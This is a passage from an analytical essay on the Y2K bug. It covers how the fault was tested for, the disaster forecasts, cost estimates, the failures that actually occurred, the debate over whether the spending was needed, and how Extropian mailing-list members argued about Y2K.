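Brown and Campbell report estimates that testing took up to half of all the money spent, because a correction in one place often caused a fault in another. Some experts found that 5% to 10% of software was still defective after repair and extensive checking. The most direct test was to set a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at its Sterling Heights assembly plant in mid-1997, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut down the reactor.

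Since no test could catch everything, the last step was to plan for failure. Companies brought in extra staff and prepared to work by hand. Japan planned to have 100,000 computer staff on call on New Year's Eve. During a rehearsal at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, staff discovered that the new MRI scanners were not wired correctly to the backup generators. The fault had nothing to do with dates and would have been just as dangerous in any power cut. If a machine was vulnerable only when the year changed, the plan could simply be to turn it off. Air Vietnam decided not to fly on 31 December or 1 January.

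### Why embedded chips caused the most uncertainty

An embedded chip is a small processor built into another machine, such as a pump, a lift or a traffic light. Many contain clocks. Brown and Campbell explain that a typical device subtracts one clock reading from another to find how much time has passed, perhaps to measure the flow through a pipe. If the device is running as 99 becomes 00, it may calculate an enormous or negative interval. If it is off then, the readings it later compares will both come from the same century, and it may work perfectly.

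An engineer therefore couldn't tell much from the type of chip alone. Petersen and colleagues describe tests in which two chips of the same model, doing the same job in different computers, behaved differently. Owners often had no documentation for the programming inside, and some didn't know that a machine contained a clock.

Nobody knew how many chips there were, either. Petersen and colleagues estimated somewhat over a billion, while Thomas cites a British government figure of about seven billion embedded systems in 1996. Estimates of the failure rate varied even more. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) records that experts were predicting 2% to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999, and 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999. For a billion chips, the earlier rate would mean 20 to 30 million failures and the later one 10,000.

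Part of the gap may come from what people counted as a failure. A device that prints the wrong year fails a compliance test but may keep pumping water. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about a tenth used dates. Of those, 4%, or about three devices, had a problem with the year 2000. Even three were worth finding, because Kraft has to destroy any food whose cooking time it can't confirm.

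### What the specialists forecast

Hillis expected missed wake-up calls, but many people with technical knowledge expected far worse, and for most of 1998 officials would not rule it out. In March GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in its testimony *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that at the current pace agencies would clearly not fix all their critical systems in time. In June Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said he didn't know whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or would set off a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

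Rick Cowles, who reported on the electricity industry, said in early 1998 that there was "a 100% chance" of losing a major portion of the American grid. None of the companies he had spoken to had seriously begun to repair their embedded controls. This was worrying, but they still had nearly two years, and a survey of unfinished work cannot justify a probability of 100%.

Petersen and colleagues, writing in *The Futurist* that autumn, thought there were too few programmers and too little time left. Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, describes their four scenarios, which combined few or many failures with a society that either held together or collapsed.

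Their argument relied on cascading failures. A bank can repair all its own computers and still stop working if the telephone company fails. They pointed out that three lines of faulty code had brought down AT&T's long-distance network in 1990, and that the loss of one satellite in May 1998 had silenced 90% of American pagers. But each failure stayed largely within one network. A social collapse would have required failures to spread between networks faster than engineers could repair them, and the two examples give little reason to expect that.

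The economic forecasts were more specific. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, predicted a worldwide recession, mainly because he expected disruption to oil supplies. In testimony reported by Computerworld, Nick Gogerty, an analyst in London, forecast $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide, including about $115 billion in the United States. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

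The most extreme forecasts came in a newsletter run by Cory Hamasaki, a mainframe programmer near Washington. *Y2K predictions, from Cory Hamasaki's newsletter* (McCullagh, 2000) collected some of them on 3 January 2000. One passage called another Great Depression the best possible case. Another predicted that most people in the northern cities would die within weeks, and a third discussed human extinction, adding that the writer was being optimistic. McCullagh chose the extracts for comic effect, so they show how extreme the forecasts became rather than what a typical programmer believed.

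By late 1999 most forecasts from official bodies and economists were mild. In May, 37 forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected Y2K to add 0.3% to the American economy in 1999, largely through stockpiling and early purchases, and to subtract the same amount in 2000. Brown and Campbell expected at most a passing effect. According to the National Press Club's *Year 2000 Computer Problem Readiness*, the President's Council found in its final quarterly report that national infrastructure would not be affected.

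De Jager's view of the danger had changed as well. His 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" had done much to raise the alarm, but he spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London, partly to stop reporters asking whether it was safe. Thomas was also fairly confident by then, because failures had not been multiplying as the date approached, though he still filled his baths with water.

### What it cost

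The $100 billion figure for the United States comes from Brown and Campbell, who based it on two other estimates. Federal Reserve analysts estimated private spending from company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then added government spending. The research firm International Data Corporation surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses. Its total left out legal fees and the repair of chips in machinery.

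| Estimate by | Covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve analysts | United States, 1998–2000 | $65 billion |
| IDC for the Commerce Department | United States, 1995–2001 | $114 billion |
| Brown and Campbell | United States, 1995–2001 | about $100 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC's Project Magellan | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
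| Gartner Group, forecast cited in 1998 | World | $300–600 billion |

Brown and Campbell were confident that the American total was at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion, the bottom of Gartner's range. The total is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear which spending to count. A company that replaced an old computer in 1998 might have bought a new one in 2000 anyway, so it could attribute all of the price to Y2K or none of it.

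The world totals are even less reliable. Many organisations estimated their costs by multiplying lines of code by a price per line, so the results depended on when they had last checked the price. Gartner thought that programmers would have to screen 180 billion lines worldwide. That would cost $180–360 billion at the 1996 rate of one or two dollars a line, but $18 billion at ten cents.

The most reliable figure is for the US federal government, whose agencies reported their spending to a central budget office. That office put the total at $8.34 billion, according to the Senate committee. The 1997 estimate had been $2.3 billion. Whether all the money was well spent is disputed.

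### What failed

By the end of February 2000, the Senate committee had learned of "hundreds of computer problems", none of which had caused serious disruption. Its list covers dozens of countries, and most entries are minor. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay to $50 million of payments under Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people.

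Thomas gives similar examples. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, a hundred years' rental at $2.50 a day. Many websites showed the year as 19100, because a program had added 1 to 99 and printed "19" in front of the result.

The most serious military failure, listed by the Senate Special Committee, was in the ground station of a Defense Department satellite intelligence system. It came at midnight Greenwich time, early evening in Washington. According to Thomas, the Pentagon couldn't process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days after that it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. He blames a mistaken Y2K repair; the satellites were not at fault.

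Nuclear plants had faults too, though accounts differ on how serious they were. At the Shika plant in Japan, the system for monitoring and reporting the weather failed, without affecting power generation. The committee also lists a substation failure at the Onagawa plant and, in its section on American utilities, minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants. Thomas repeats a claim that fifteen reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the committee mentions no shutdowns in its entries for Japan, Spain and the United States. Power companies would have found it hard to hide fifteen shutdowns, so the claim needs better evidence than an entry in a list.

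One failure seriously harmed patients and was discovered only months later. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, screened pregnant women from nine hospitals for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Its software combined blood results with each woman's age, weight and length of pregnancy, as The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* explains. From 4 January 2000, the software miscalculated the women's ages. Older women are at higher risk, so a wrong age could put a high-risk woman in the low-risk group.

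The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* summarises the official inquiry. By 24 May, 150 women had received incorrect results. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but thought the mix of women had changed. The inquiry found that the service's earlier success had made staff overconfident in the software. The fault was harder to recognise than one that shuts down a slot machine, because the program kept producing believable results.

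The Sheffield case also shows why official reviews written in early 2000 are incomplete. In April the UK Government reported "a handful of minor Bug failures" across its departments, all quickly fixed, but nobody had yet found the screening error, which was then in its fourth month.

The committee had reason to think it had missed some faults, because companies and governments gained nothing by reporting them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Deseret News quotes Bennett as saying that many people with problems overseas were "simply embarrassed".

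But its list also includes entries that may have had nothing to do with Y2K. One is a failure of emergency telephones in Minneapolis on 30 January, which the list attributes to a system upgrade. The committee could not verify each case or trace it to the date change, so counting the entries does not give a reliable total. Overcounting or undercounting does not change the main finding, because no long blackout or collapse of a banking system occurred, and everyone would have noticed if one had.

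### 2020 and 2038

Windowing only postponed some failures. Thomas warned in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would fail when their windows ran out. A program with a pivot of 20 reached that point on 1 January 2020. Reporters that month blamed expired windows for several faults, including parking meters in New York that stopped accepting cards. Programs with later pivots will reach the end of their windows in later years.

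Another date limit, unrelated to two-digit years, falls in 2038. Many computers running Unix, or an operating system descended from it, store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older versions keep this number in 32 binary digits, one of which gives its sign, so the largest number they can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that limit after a little over 68 years, at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later it typically wraps round to the most negative number available, which represents a moment in December 1901.

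Storing the count in 64 bits postpones the limit by billions of years, and newer systems already do so. The Senate committee did not expect widespread trouble in 2038, partly because Y2K had made programmers aware of such dates. But awareness alone had not been enough before Y2K. De Jager's boss knew about the year 2000 problem in 1978, when he also had decades to fix it.

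## Whether the Y2K disaster was prevented or exaggerated

The predicted Y2K disaster did not happen on 1 January 2000. Programmers took this as proof that the repairs had worked, while sceptics concluded that the repairs had been unnecessary. Either explanation fits the lack of a disaster, so anyone who cites Y2K as a precedent, for AI or for anything else, needs other evidence to know which is right.

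The difficulty is called the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. When a flood wall keeps a town dry, the river at least leaves a mark on the wall, but a payroll program that ran normally in January 2000 looked the same whether somebody had repaired it in 1998 or it had never had a fault. In an interview for American public radio, *Y2K* (Summers, 2024), the Purdue University historian Zachary Loeb said that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

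### How much a quiet night proves

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much an observation should change a belief, by comparing how probable the observation is under each explanation. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose the probability of a quiet night was 0.8 if the hazard was real and people had repaired it, since they might have missed something, and 0.98 if the hazard was exaggerated. Someone who began with even odds should then move to odds of 0.98 to 0.8 in favour of exaggeration, which raises its probability only slightly, from 50% to 55%.

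In a place that repaired little, a quiet night would be surprising if the hazard was real, with a probability of perhaps 0.1, but likely if the hazard was exaggerated, at perhaps 0.95. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 9.5, gives about 11.6 to 1, or a 92% probability that the hazard was exaggerated.

Nearly all of that depends on the 0.1. If the place had few vulnerable computers, or benefited from other people's repairs, a quiet night was likely there even if the hazard was real. Raising the 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the final probability to 66%. The calculation also treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, but both could be partly true, because people can exaggerate the effects of a real fault.

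### Countries, small firms and schools that did little

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argued in detail in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted, though he allowed that it had prevented some fairly minor problems. He had already suggested in the *Australian Financial Review* in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He put the cost at A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide, but suspected that the Australian figure was too high, because the federal government, which had worked more systematically than most, put the cost of its own programme at only A$544 million.

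Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break, except for critical ones that have to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation. Suppose that checking a machine costs $500, that one machine in a hundred has a fault, and that a fault costs $5,000 more if it appears in use than if someone finds it first. The check saves $50 on average, a tenth of what it costs. If a fault in use would cost $1 million more, as it might on an oil platform, the same check saves $10,000. The right policy therefore varies by machine, and Quiggin complained that the English-speaking countries had tried to check nearly everything.

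Italy was his main example. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and the committee's head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some of the countries they considered unprepared. Europe then had no serious trouble at midnight.

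Quiggin reported that small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare also reopened in January with few problems or none. The United States alone had more than 23 million small businesses, so a serious hazard should have caused noticeable failures in some of them. But he had no survey of either group, and the President's Council, which had worried about small firms, admitted that it couldn't easily tell how many had had problems.

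Quiggin also thought the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Many organisations had already begun their financial year 2000, some of them poorly prepared, yet Quiggin knew of no failure in a critical system. Doubling that count still gave zero, so his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero.

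This conclusion is too confident. By a common rule of thumb, seeing no events in a period is compatible with an expected number of up to about three, which would allow five or six critical failures in 2000. But even six, scattered around the world, would not be a collapse, so the weaker conclusion still counts heavily against the doomsayers.

Quiggin's argument from design is less convincing. He argued that date calculations go wrong so often that competent designers don't let critical machinery depend on them, and that earlier leap years had produced no publicity about serious failures. But a leap-year fault had shut down the aluminium plant, and a clock test had shut down the Swedish reactor. Quiggin conceded that not every designer was competent, and before the date arrived, owners had no easy way to tell whether their machines had been built by one who was.

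### The replies

Defenders of Y2K spending gave reasons to expect few serious computer failures in places that had done little repair work, even if the hazard was real. In effect, they argued that 0.1 was too low a probability for that outcome.

One reason was that repairs had become cheap. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a World Bank-funded body under United Nations auspices, argued that late starters had "leapfrogged" the others because they had better, cheaper tools and knew where to look. The first engineers to test power plants and lifts did not know which processors would fail, and they found serious risks in only a few situations. Once they had shared their results, nobody else had to repeat the search. Young's *Reflection on Y2K* also summarises surveys which found that companies that started late usually beat the deadline.

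Italy spent more than Quiggin's account suggests. The Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for its number of digital systems. Thomas reproduces some of the results.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
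| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

By this measure Italy spent half as much as the United States, but a single year's figures overstate the relative effort of a country that started late. American organisations spent about $100 billion over the whole period, or roughly $580 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, it spent closer to a sixth as much per line. Bulgaria's $2 per line would support Quiggin's argument better, but Bulgaria probably had far fewer computers per telephone line than the United States.

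Defenders also argued that many of these places depended less on vulnerable computers. Officials in Russia and Ukraine had said before the rollover that their nuclear plants were too old to contain the automation people feared, and Best (2000), in *The Y2K Computer Bug*, judged that they were probably right. Small firms and schools mostly had personal computers, not thirty-year-old mainframe programs. Thomas explains that many personal computers started up with the wrong year but worked correctly once somebody set the date. Fix on failure was easy in these cases, but that is very little evidence that it would have worked for a bank with thousands of programs that pass data to one another.

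Quiggin called this reply absurd when applied to Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that the countries with the most old mainframe code should have suffered most under the usual account of Y2K.

Shared software better explains why Italy had few problems. A supplier that corrects an accounting package for its American customers can send the same correction to its Italian ones. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought it had underestimated multinational companies, which repaired their foreign sites and influenced the countries around them. It also found that many countries had set their clocks back, which postponed the repair.

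Quiggin objected that if engineers really had to check vast numbers of individual devices, nobody could have piggybacked on anyone else's work, and that if piggybacking was possible, Australia should have done it too. His point about devices applies to embedded chips, but not to software that thousands of customers buy from one supplier. His point about Australia is harder to answer. Somebody had to go first, and the Center argues that the countries most dependent on technology couldn't risk waiting. That may justify what American banks did, but it doesn't explain why a small firm in Queensland had to hurry.

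The last reply was that people had fixed many failures without telling anyone. In a passage that Quiggin quotes, the President's Council noted that over 70% of companies had reported Y2K glitches in surveys before the rollover, while the public had heard of almost none. Small firms presumably fixed their failures just as quietly in January. Quiggin took this as a concession, because he had recommended fixing faults quickly when they appeared. He was right about faults that are easy to see, but people can't fix errors they haven't noticed, and those in the Sheffield screening program were not obvious.

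### Why the size of the budgets proves little

In January 2000, Congressman Stephen Horn defended the Y2K spending by arguing that companies with shareholders couldn't afford to squander hundreds of millions of dollars on unnecessary repairs. "Boards of directors would not permit it," he told a hearing, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000).

Quiggin's account of incentives explains why boards might well have permitted overspending. A manager who chose to wait could save the firm some money, but would take the blame if anything failed. In the United States, the firm could also expect a lawsuit, before jurors who could easily understand the problem with two-digit years. A manager who overspent could claim that the spending had prevented failures. A hundred boards reaching the same decision under the same pressure is much weaker evidence than a hundred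 independent judgements. Quiggin thought the threat of lawsuits also helped to explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, which have similar legal traditions and whose people read one another's news.

Evidence of exaggeration also comes from inside the repair effort. Umpleby describes the manager of a large British project who expected the effects to be small but didn't tell his worried superiors, because he needed their support to get changes made. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. The technology journalist Robert Cringely thought computer departments had used Y2K, which their chief executives didn't understand, to buy things the departments had always wanted (*Remembering Y2K*, 2009).

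A programmer who commented on Quiggin's retrospective blog post *Y2K* once had to complete a compliance report for a calculator program whose results did not depend on the year. He complained that journalists call preparation a waste if nothing goes wrong and call the lack of it negligence if something does. His complaint seems compatible with Quiggin's view that overspending carried no penalty, because the two concern different penalties. Newspapers mocked the people who had done the repairs, but nobody sued them.

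Some officials had urged calm before 2000. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury advised that the greatest immediate threat appeared to be a loss of business and consumer confidence, and was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks.

Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the spending had been worthwhile. Quiggin found that Australia's official report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found in 2009 that no public or academic body had looked into the question since the Senate committee finished. The committee had judged the spending necessary because the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous. Spending can be justified by the evidence available at the time even if it turns out to have achieved little, but this defence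 is weaker for decisions made in late 1999, by which time experts had sharply cut their forecast of chip failures.

### What the engineers found

The faults that testers found before 2000 are the closest thing we have to a measure of the damage Y2K would have done without repairs. Thomas lists several. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. BP Exploration found an error on its oil platforms and told its consultants that the discovery justified its whole Y2K programme. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose control of their steering. When testers set the clocks at London's Millennium Dome to five minutes before midnight and waited, errors scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them.

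These cases rule out the theory that consultants invented the fault, but they are less useful for measuring the harm it would have done. A missile that won't fire, for example, matters much only during an air raid. Thomas chose striking examples and doesn't say how many tests found nothing. Another programmer who replied to Quiggin's blog post had worked on a Y2K project and found no real problems himself, though others on it did. He thought a team could check a hundred modules without finding anything and then find a serious fault in the next one.

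John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, made the strongest claim. In a January 2000 interview that Quiggin cites, he said that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. Peter de Jager was more modest, telling Time, "We had a problem. For the most part, we fixed it."

Thomas is somewhere between them. In a comment piece carried by Gulf Times, he wrote that the people who had worked nights and weekends were angry when others treated their success as proof that there had been no serious threat. But he concedes in his lecture that salesmen, headline writers and religious sects exaggerated the danger to some extent, and adds that some exaggeration was necessary to get anyone to act.

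Thomas also makes a more important concession, that repairs were only part of the reason failures did not cascade from one company to another. He says the largest companies had put great effort into their own systems and the connections between them, but also that the systems turned out to be less tightly interdependent than people had feared. That would have been true without any repairs, so the risk of a general collapse had always been lower than the forecasters thought.

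### Journalists and historians

Declan McCullagh, who covered Y2K for *Wired*'s news service, made fun of the doomsayers without denying the fault. In *How Y2K doomsayers got it wrong* (McCullagh, 1999), a reply to a critic that January, he said he had always believed Y2K could be a catastrophe if people didn't do enough work in time. Months of interviews had made him more optimistic about infrastructure, but he stood by his earlier articles. His position was reasonable but also very safe, because he didn't say how much work would be enough and so it was consistent with either a quiet night or a disaster.

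Cringely took more of a risk by presenting a television programme that played down the danger. He reports in *Y2K* that he received about 700 heated e-mails within a week, mostly from survivalists and others who expected disaster. He heard from none of them after 1 January.

Loeb's work is the main attempt by a historian to challenge Y2K's reputation. In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (2023), he objects to the "condescension of hindsight" in accounts that treat Y2K as little more than a panic. In the radio interview, he distinguished what the public imagined from what specialists expected. By the start of 1999, he said, officials and people in the industry were predicting nothing worse than a bump in the road. He also described community groups that prepared by organising food banks and getting to know their neighbours.

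The contrast between public and specialists is useful but slightly oversimplified. In an earlier article for Newsday, Loeb himself noted that predictions of doom had not come only from the fringe, and that the Senate committee still had concerns in September 1999. Polls from that time show that most of the public expected no major problems.

Loeb's comparison of costs in the same article is weaker. He wrote that the $100 billion spent in the United States "dwarfs the estimated cost of doing nothing", which literally means that the repairs cost far more than they saved, as Quiggin concluded. Loeb surely meant the reverse, but he cited no estimate. A historian can show from documents that the programmers worked hard and believed in the danger, but not what would have happened without their work.

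### What the doomsayers said in January

Gary North, a Christian writer, ran one of the best-known Y2K websites. WORLD's *'Feeling a little let down'* reports that on 3 January he was still warning that "supply chains remain an issue". On 5 January he accepted that his assessment had been "incorrect", in a statement copied in *Gary North responds to my Y2K article* (McCullagh, 2000). He had not expected "fix on failure", which meant repairing systems only after they broke, to work as well as spending $500 billion. He was "perplexed" that companies and countries that had spent almost nothing were doing as well as Microsoft. Although North had warned about Y2K, this is the same argument that Quiggin makes.

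By 7 January North had found an analogy, recorded in *On This Day Pre-Y2K*, the novelist Kevin Shay's collection of online quotations (Shay, 2000). In 1971 an earthquake cracked a dam above Los Angeles. The police told the people below it to leave, and bulldozer drivers worked all day to fill the crack. North argued that leaving was sensible even though the dam held, and that the programmers had likewise "saved the day". The analogy is a good defence of taking precautions, but it doesn't explain why computer systems that nobody had fixed also kept working, which had puzzled him two days earlier.

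Ed Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, took longer to admit he was wrong. In March 1998 he wrote that New York and a dozen other American cities would resemble Beirut. Norvig quotes this forecast and says Yourdon softened it in October 1999. After the rollover, Yourdon wrote in an essay posted by the Co-Intelligence Institute that it was "far too early" to say that anyone had exaggerated the threat from embedded chips. Some patience was reasonable, since Gartner expected failures to peak in the middle of 2000. By May, however, he had told a reporter "I was wrong", according to *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000).

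Others still predicted disaster but no longer gave a date. Michael Hyatt, a Christian publisher who had written three Y2K books, told his readers that they were probably feeling "a little let down" but that things were "far from over". McCullagh (2000), in *The End of the End Is Nigh*, found the most vocal believers insisting that the bug could still eventually end Western civilisation. Quiggin remembers a few people suggesting that the system had collapsed and that somebody was hiding it. By contrast, Jerry Jenkins, who wrote the *Left Behind* novels about the Rapture with Tim LaHaye, said that they regretted having talked about Y2K.

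Many of their followers were more relieved than disappointed. One man in Shay's collection had sent his friends thousands of pages of warnings over three years. When they rang on New Year's Day, only his brother made fun of him. He slept better than he had in those three years and felt like a pardoned convict. Another, Tom Benjamin, was angrier. On 3 January he wrote on a Y2K newsgroup that he had always known North was "over the top", but that he had trusted Gartner, the US Senate and several governments. He now thought that in much of industry the work "never had to get done", and that officials could have announced this a year earlier.

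Ken Winters, who had not been worried, argued on the same newsgroup that people who expected disaster had spent three to five years writing books and collecting stories, while people who saw no great danger had little reason to write anything. By the time the unworried people joined in, they were arguing with readers who had already made up their minds. Anyone who judged the risk by the number of articles in 1998 would have overestimated it, even if every author was sincere.

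### A split verdict

The fault was real. Testers found it in working systems before the date, and it harmed patients in Sheffield afterwards. Quiggin never denied this.

A collapse was probably never likely, although in 1997 nobody had enough evidence to say so with confidence. It would have required power, telephones and transport to fail together for long periods. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had an incentive to stress the danger it had worked against, but it reported that a "failure" in the chips of a power or telephone network often gave managers wrong information without interrupting service. Too few forecasters had asked whether such failures would have serious consequences.

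The Center thought that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. If so, a world that repaired nothing would have faced months of trouble with wages, pensions and bank accounts. That trouble would have fallen well short of ending civilisation, but it would have justified a large repair programme. No country tested what would happen without repairs, because even those that made few could use software that others had corrected.

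Quiggin's argument is strongest on whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. The lack of trouble in small firms is good evidence against checking every machine in an office, though not against repairing a bank's ledgers. In his later blog post, he accepted that large organisations with date-critical systems had needed their repairs and had done them well. He had served on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, where the official advice extended to the microwave ovens. Thomas agrees that suppliers sold customers upgrades they didn't need. The two disagree mostly about how much of the money belongs in each category. Nobody sorted the bills at the time, so there is no good estimate.

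## What singularity believers said about Y2K

Most of the quarrel over Y2K took place after the event, but the Extropians were arguing about it on their e-mail list by April 1998. The archived messages are dated, so we can check their predictions against what happened.

*a double feature on the extropians*, a post about the group, names Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the programmer Hal Finney among its prominent members. The list's archive records only the people who posted, and people who weren't worried had little reason to write, as Ken Winters remarked of the Y2K newsgroup. When Derek Strong asked for sceptical reading on Y2K, Warrl kyree Tale'sedrin, a programmer who expected at most two or three 60-hour weeks of repair work, warned him that there wouldn't be much. The messages can therefore show which views members argued for, but not how common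 each view was in the movement.

### The first alarm

In April 1998 Arjen Kamphuis sent the list some of Gary North's warnings and asked how a crash would affect the members' own plans. He asked how long Alcor, a cryonics company, could look after its frozen patients without power, and whether a loss of public trust in computers would set back AI research and the singularity. Kamphuis feared that Y2K would delay the singularity, while the fundamentalists Saffo described took it as a sign that the end was near.

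Finney replied that Alcor's staff topped up the liquid nitrogen by hand every few days, so only a collapse of civilisation would endanger the patients. He also didn't expect people to turn against computers, and said Y2K wouldn't make him distrust his microwave.

Finney had been quite alarmed at first. He had read Ed Yourdon's book, looked up companies that sold a year's supply of food, and worked out how much of his garage it would fill. Then he looked into the people giving the warnings. Yourdon was selling his services as a Y2K consultant. North had written dozens of religious books, so Finney concluded that North saw Y2K as part of the end times.

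Finney had misread North. The book review he quoted linked North with postmillennialism, which puts Christ's return after the good age. Platt (1998), in *y2k = face on mars . . . Not!*, pointed out the next day that North did not believe in an imminent Second Coming. Platt took Y2K very seriously and challenged the list to name one large company that even claimed to have finished its repairs. Finney had good reason to distrust both men, but he couldn't judge from their motives whether a power station would fail. A power engineer's criticisms of Yourdon, which he had read, were better evidence.

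Finney still expected local failures, rising unemployment and perhaps a severe recession. He was too gloomy, as the American economy kept growing until 2001. Dan Fabulich was closer to what happened when he told Kamphuis, "You're frustratingly safe, this time," though he added that horror stories could cause a real crash if they frightened everyone into withdrawing their money.

### "Better a bad image than dead"

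Other members worried about how this looked. In *The image of transhumanism*, Sandberg (1998), a Swedish researcher and one of the list's most active members, complained that many people already thought extropians were "gun-toting survivalists" who believed in a "technocalypse", and that talk of surviving Y2K, building fortified island nations and escaping into space wasn't helping. Two days later, Sandberg suggested that practical advice on Y2K would be good publicity, because critics often said that transhumanists only talked.

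A programmer whose name is missing from the archived message didn't care about the image, writing, "Better a bad image than dead." He put the chance that some major systems would go down for weeks at 90% or more. Preparing would cost him about $40 in lost interest, since he was buying things he would have bought eventually.

His argument for preparing doesn't depend on the 90% figure. If the supplies would save him from $10,000 worth of harm in a breakdown, they are worth $40 as long as the probability of a breakdown is above 0.4%. So his purchase, like the stockpiling in Gallup's polls, is a poor measure of belief.

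### Y2K in the singularity debate

In September 1998 the list held a two-week open discussion of Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had first invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Two members brought up Y2K in singularity threads that month and drew very different lessons from it.

Den Otter was arguing with Yudkowsky about who would survive the Singularity. He wanted members to get rich and pay for their own research into upgrading human minds. He wrote that most people seemed to be in denial even about Y2K, "which is *nothing* compared to the Singularity", and he thought the Singularity would overwhelm them before they understood what was happening.

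Finney was more hopeful. Another member had remarked that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so organisations can already do things beyond any one mind. Finney thought the most extreme Y2K pessimists had missed this when they concluded that nobody could fix the fault because nobody could understand all of it. He allowed that Y2K might still be catastrophic, but his reasoning holds up well, because each programmer only had to understand one part of the problem and its connections to the others.

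### Max More against the doomsayers

The list's sharpest exchange on Y2K took place on 11 February 1999. A member posting as mark@unicorn.com (1999) made eight predictions and said it would be surprising if life came close to normal before the middle of 2000. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, answered the same day. "The Y2K doomsayers are going to look silly a year from now," More wrote, "at least in regard to the USA."

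| Subject | Mark's prediction | More's reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government systems | A large fraction will not work | The systems that pay benefits are the furthest ahead in repairs | Minor faults, quickly fixed |
| Riots | Nearly inevitable, perhaps with troops on the streets | Will bet against unrest in the US | No riots over Y2K |
| Banks | Runs late in 1999 | Banks will be fine | No runs |
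| Shares | Collapse late in 1999 | Perhaps a short dip, perhaps a rise | Rose to the end of the year |
| Other countries | Russia and Japan "doomed", China in big trouble | A bigger threat in Asia and South America than in the US | Few serious problems |
| War | North Korea, Iraq and others take advantage | Sees little reason to think US forces will be out of action | No such war |
| Civil war | Likely in the US if martial law lasts too long | Will bet against it | None |
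| Business and jobs | Some big organisations collapse, with up to millions out of work | Little or no effect on unemployment | US unemployment stayed near 4% |

Mark was wrong on all eight. Best records that American shares rose until the last trading day of December, and that Citibank saw no more withdrawals than it would expect before a long holiday weekend. The SPLC's *Anti-Semitic, Christian Identity Believers Surprised at Result of Y2K* reports that many people on the radical right had expected martial law or revolutionary violence, but neither happened.

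More was right about the United States but less accurate about the rest of the world. Pakistan's stock exchange had to close on 4 January and the fault affected aluminium makers in South Korea and Venezuela, but many Asian countries that had done nothing reported no problems. More had at least wondered whether these countries' computers were old enough to have the fault. He deserves little credit for his forecast on shares, which allowed for both a fall and a rise. Anyone who predicts that civilisation will continue will be right nearly every year, so his good score doesn't show much forecasting skill.

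His offers of bets were more useful than the forecasts. He asked Mark for a claim about civil war specific enough to bet on, and for an unemployment figure and a time period. Those details would have mattered, because a carelessly worded bet could have paid Mark for an event that had nothing to do with computers. Mark had said he wouldn't be surprised to see troops patrolling the streets by the end of the year, and in December 1999 the National Guard patrolled Seattle because of protests against the World Trade Organization.

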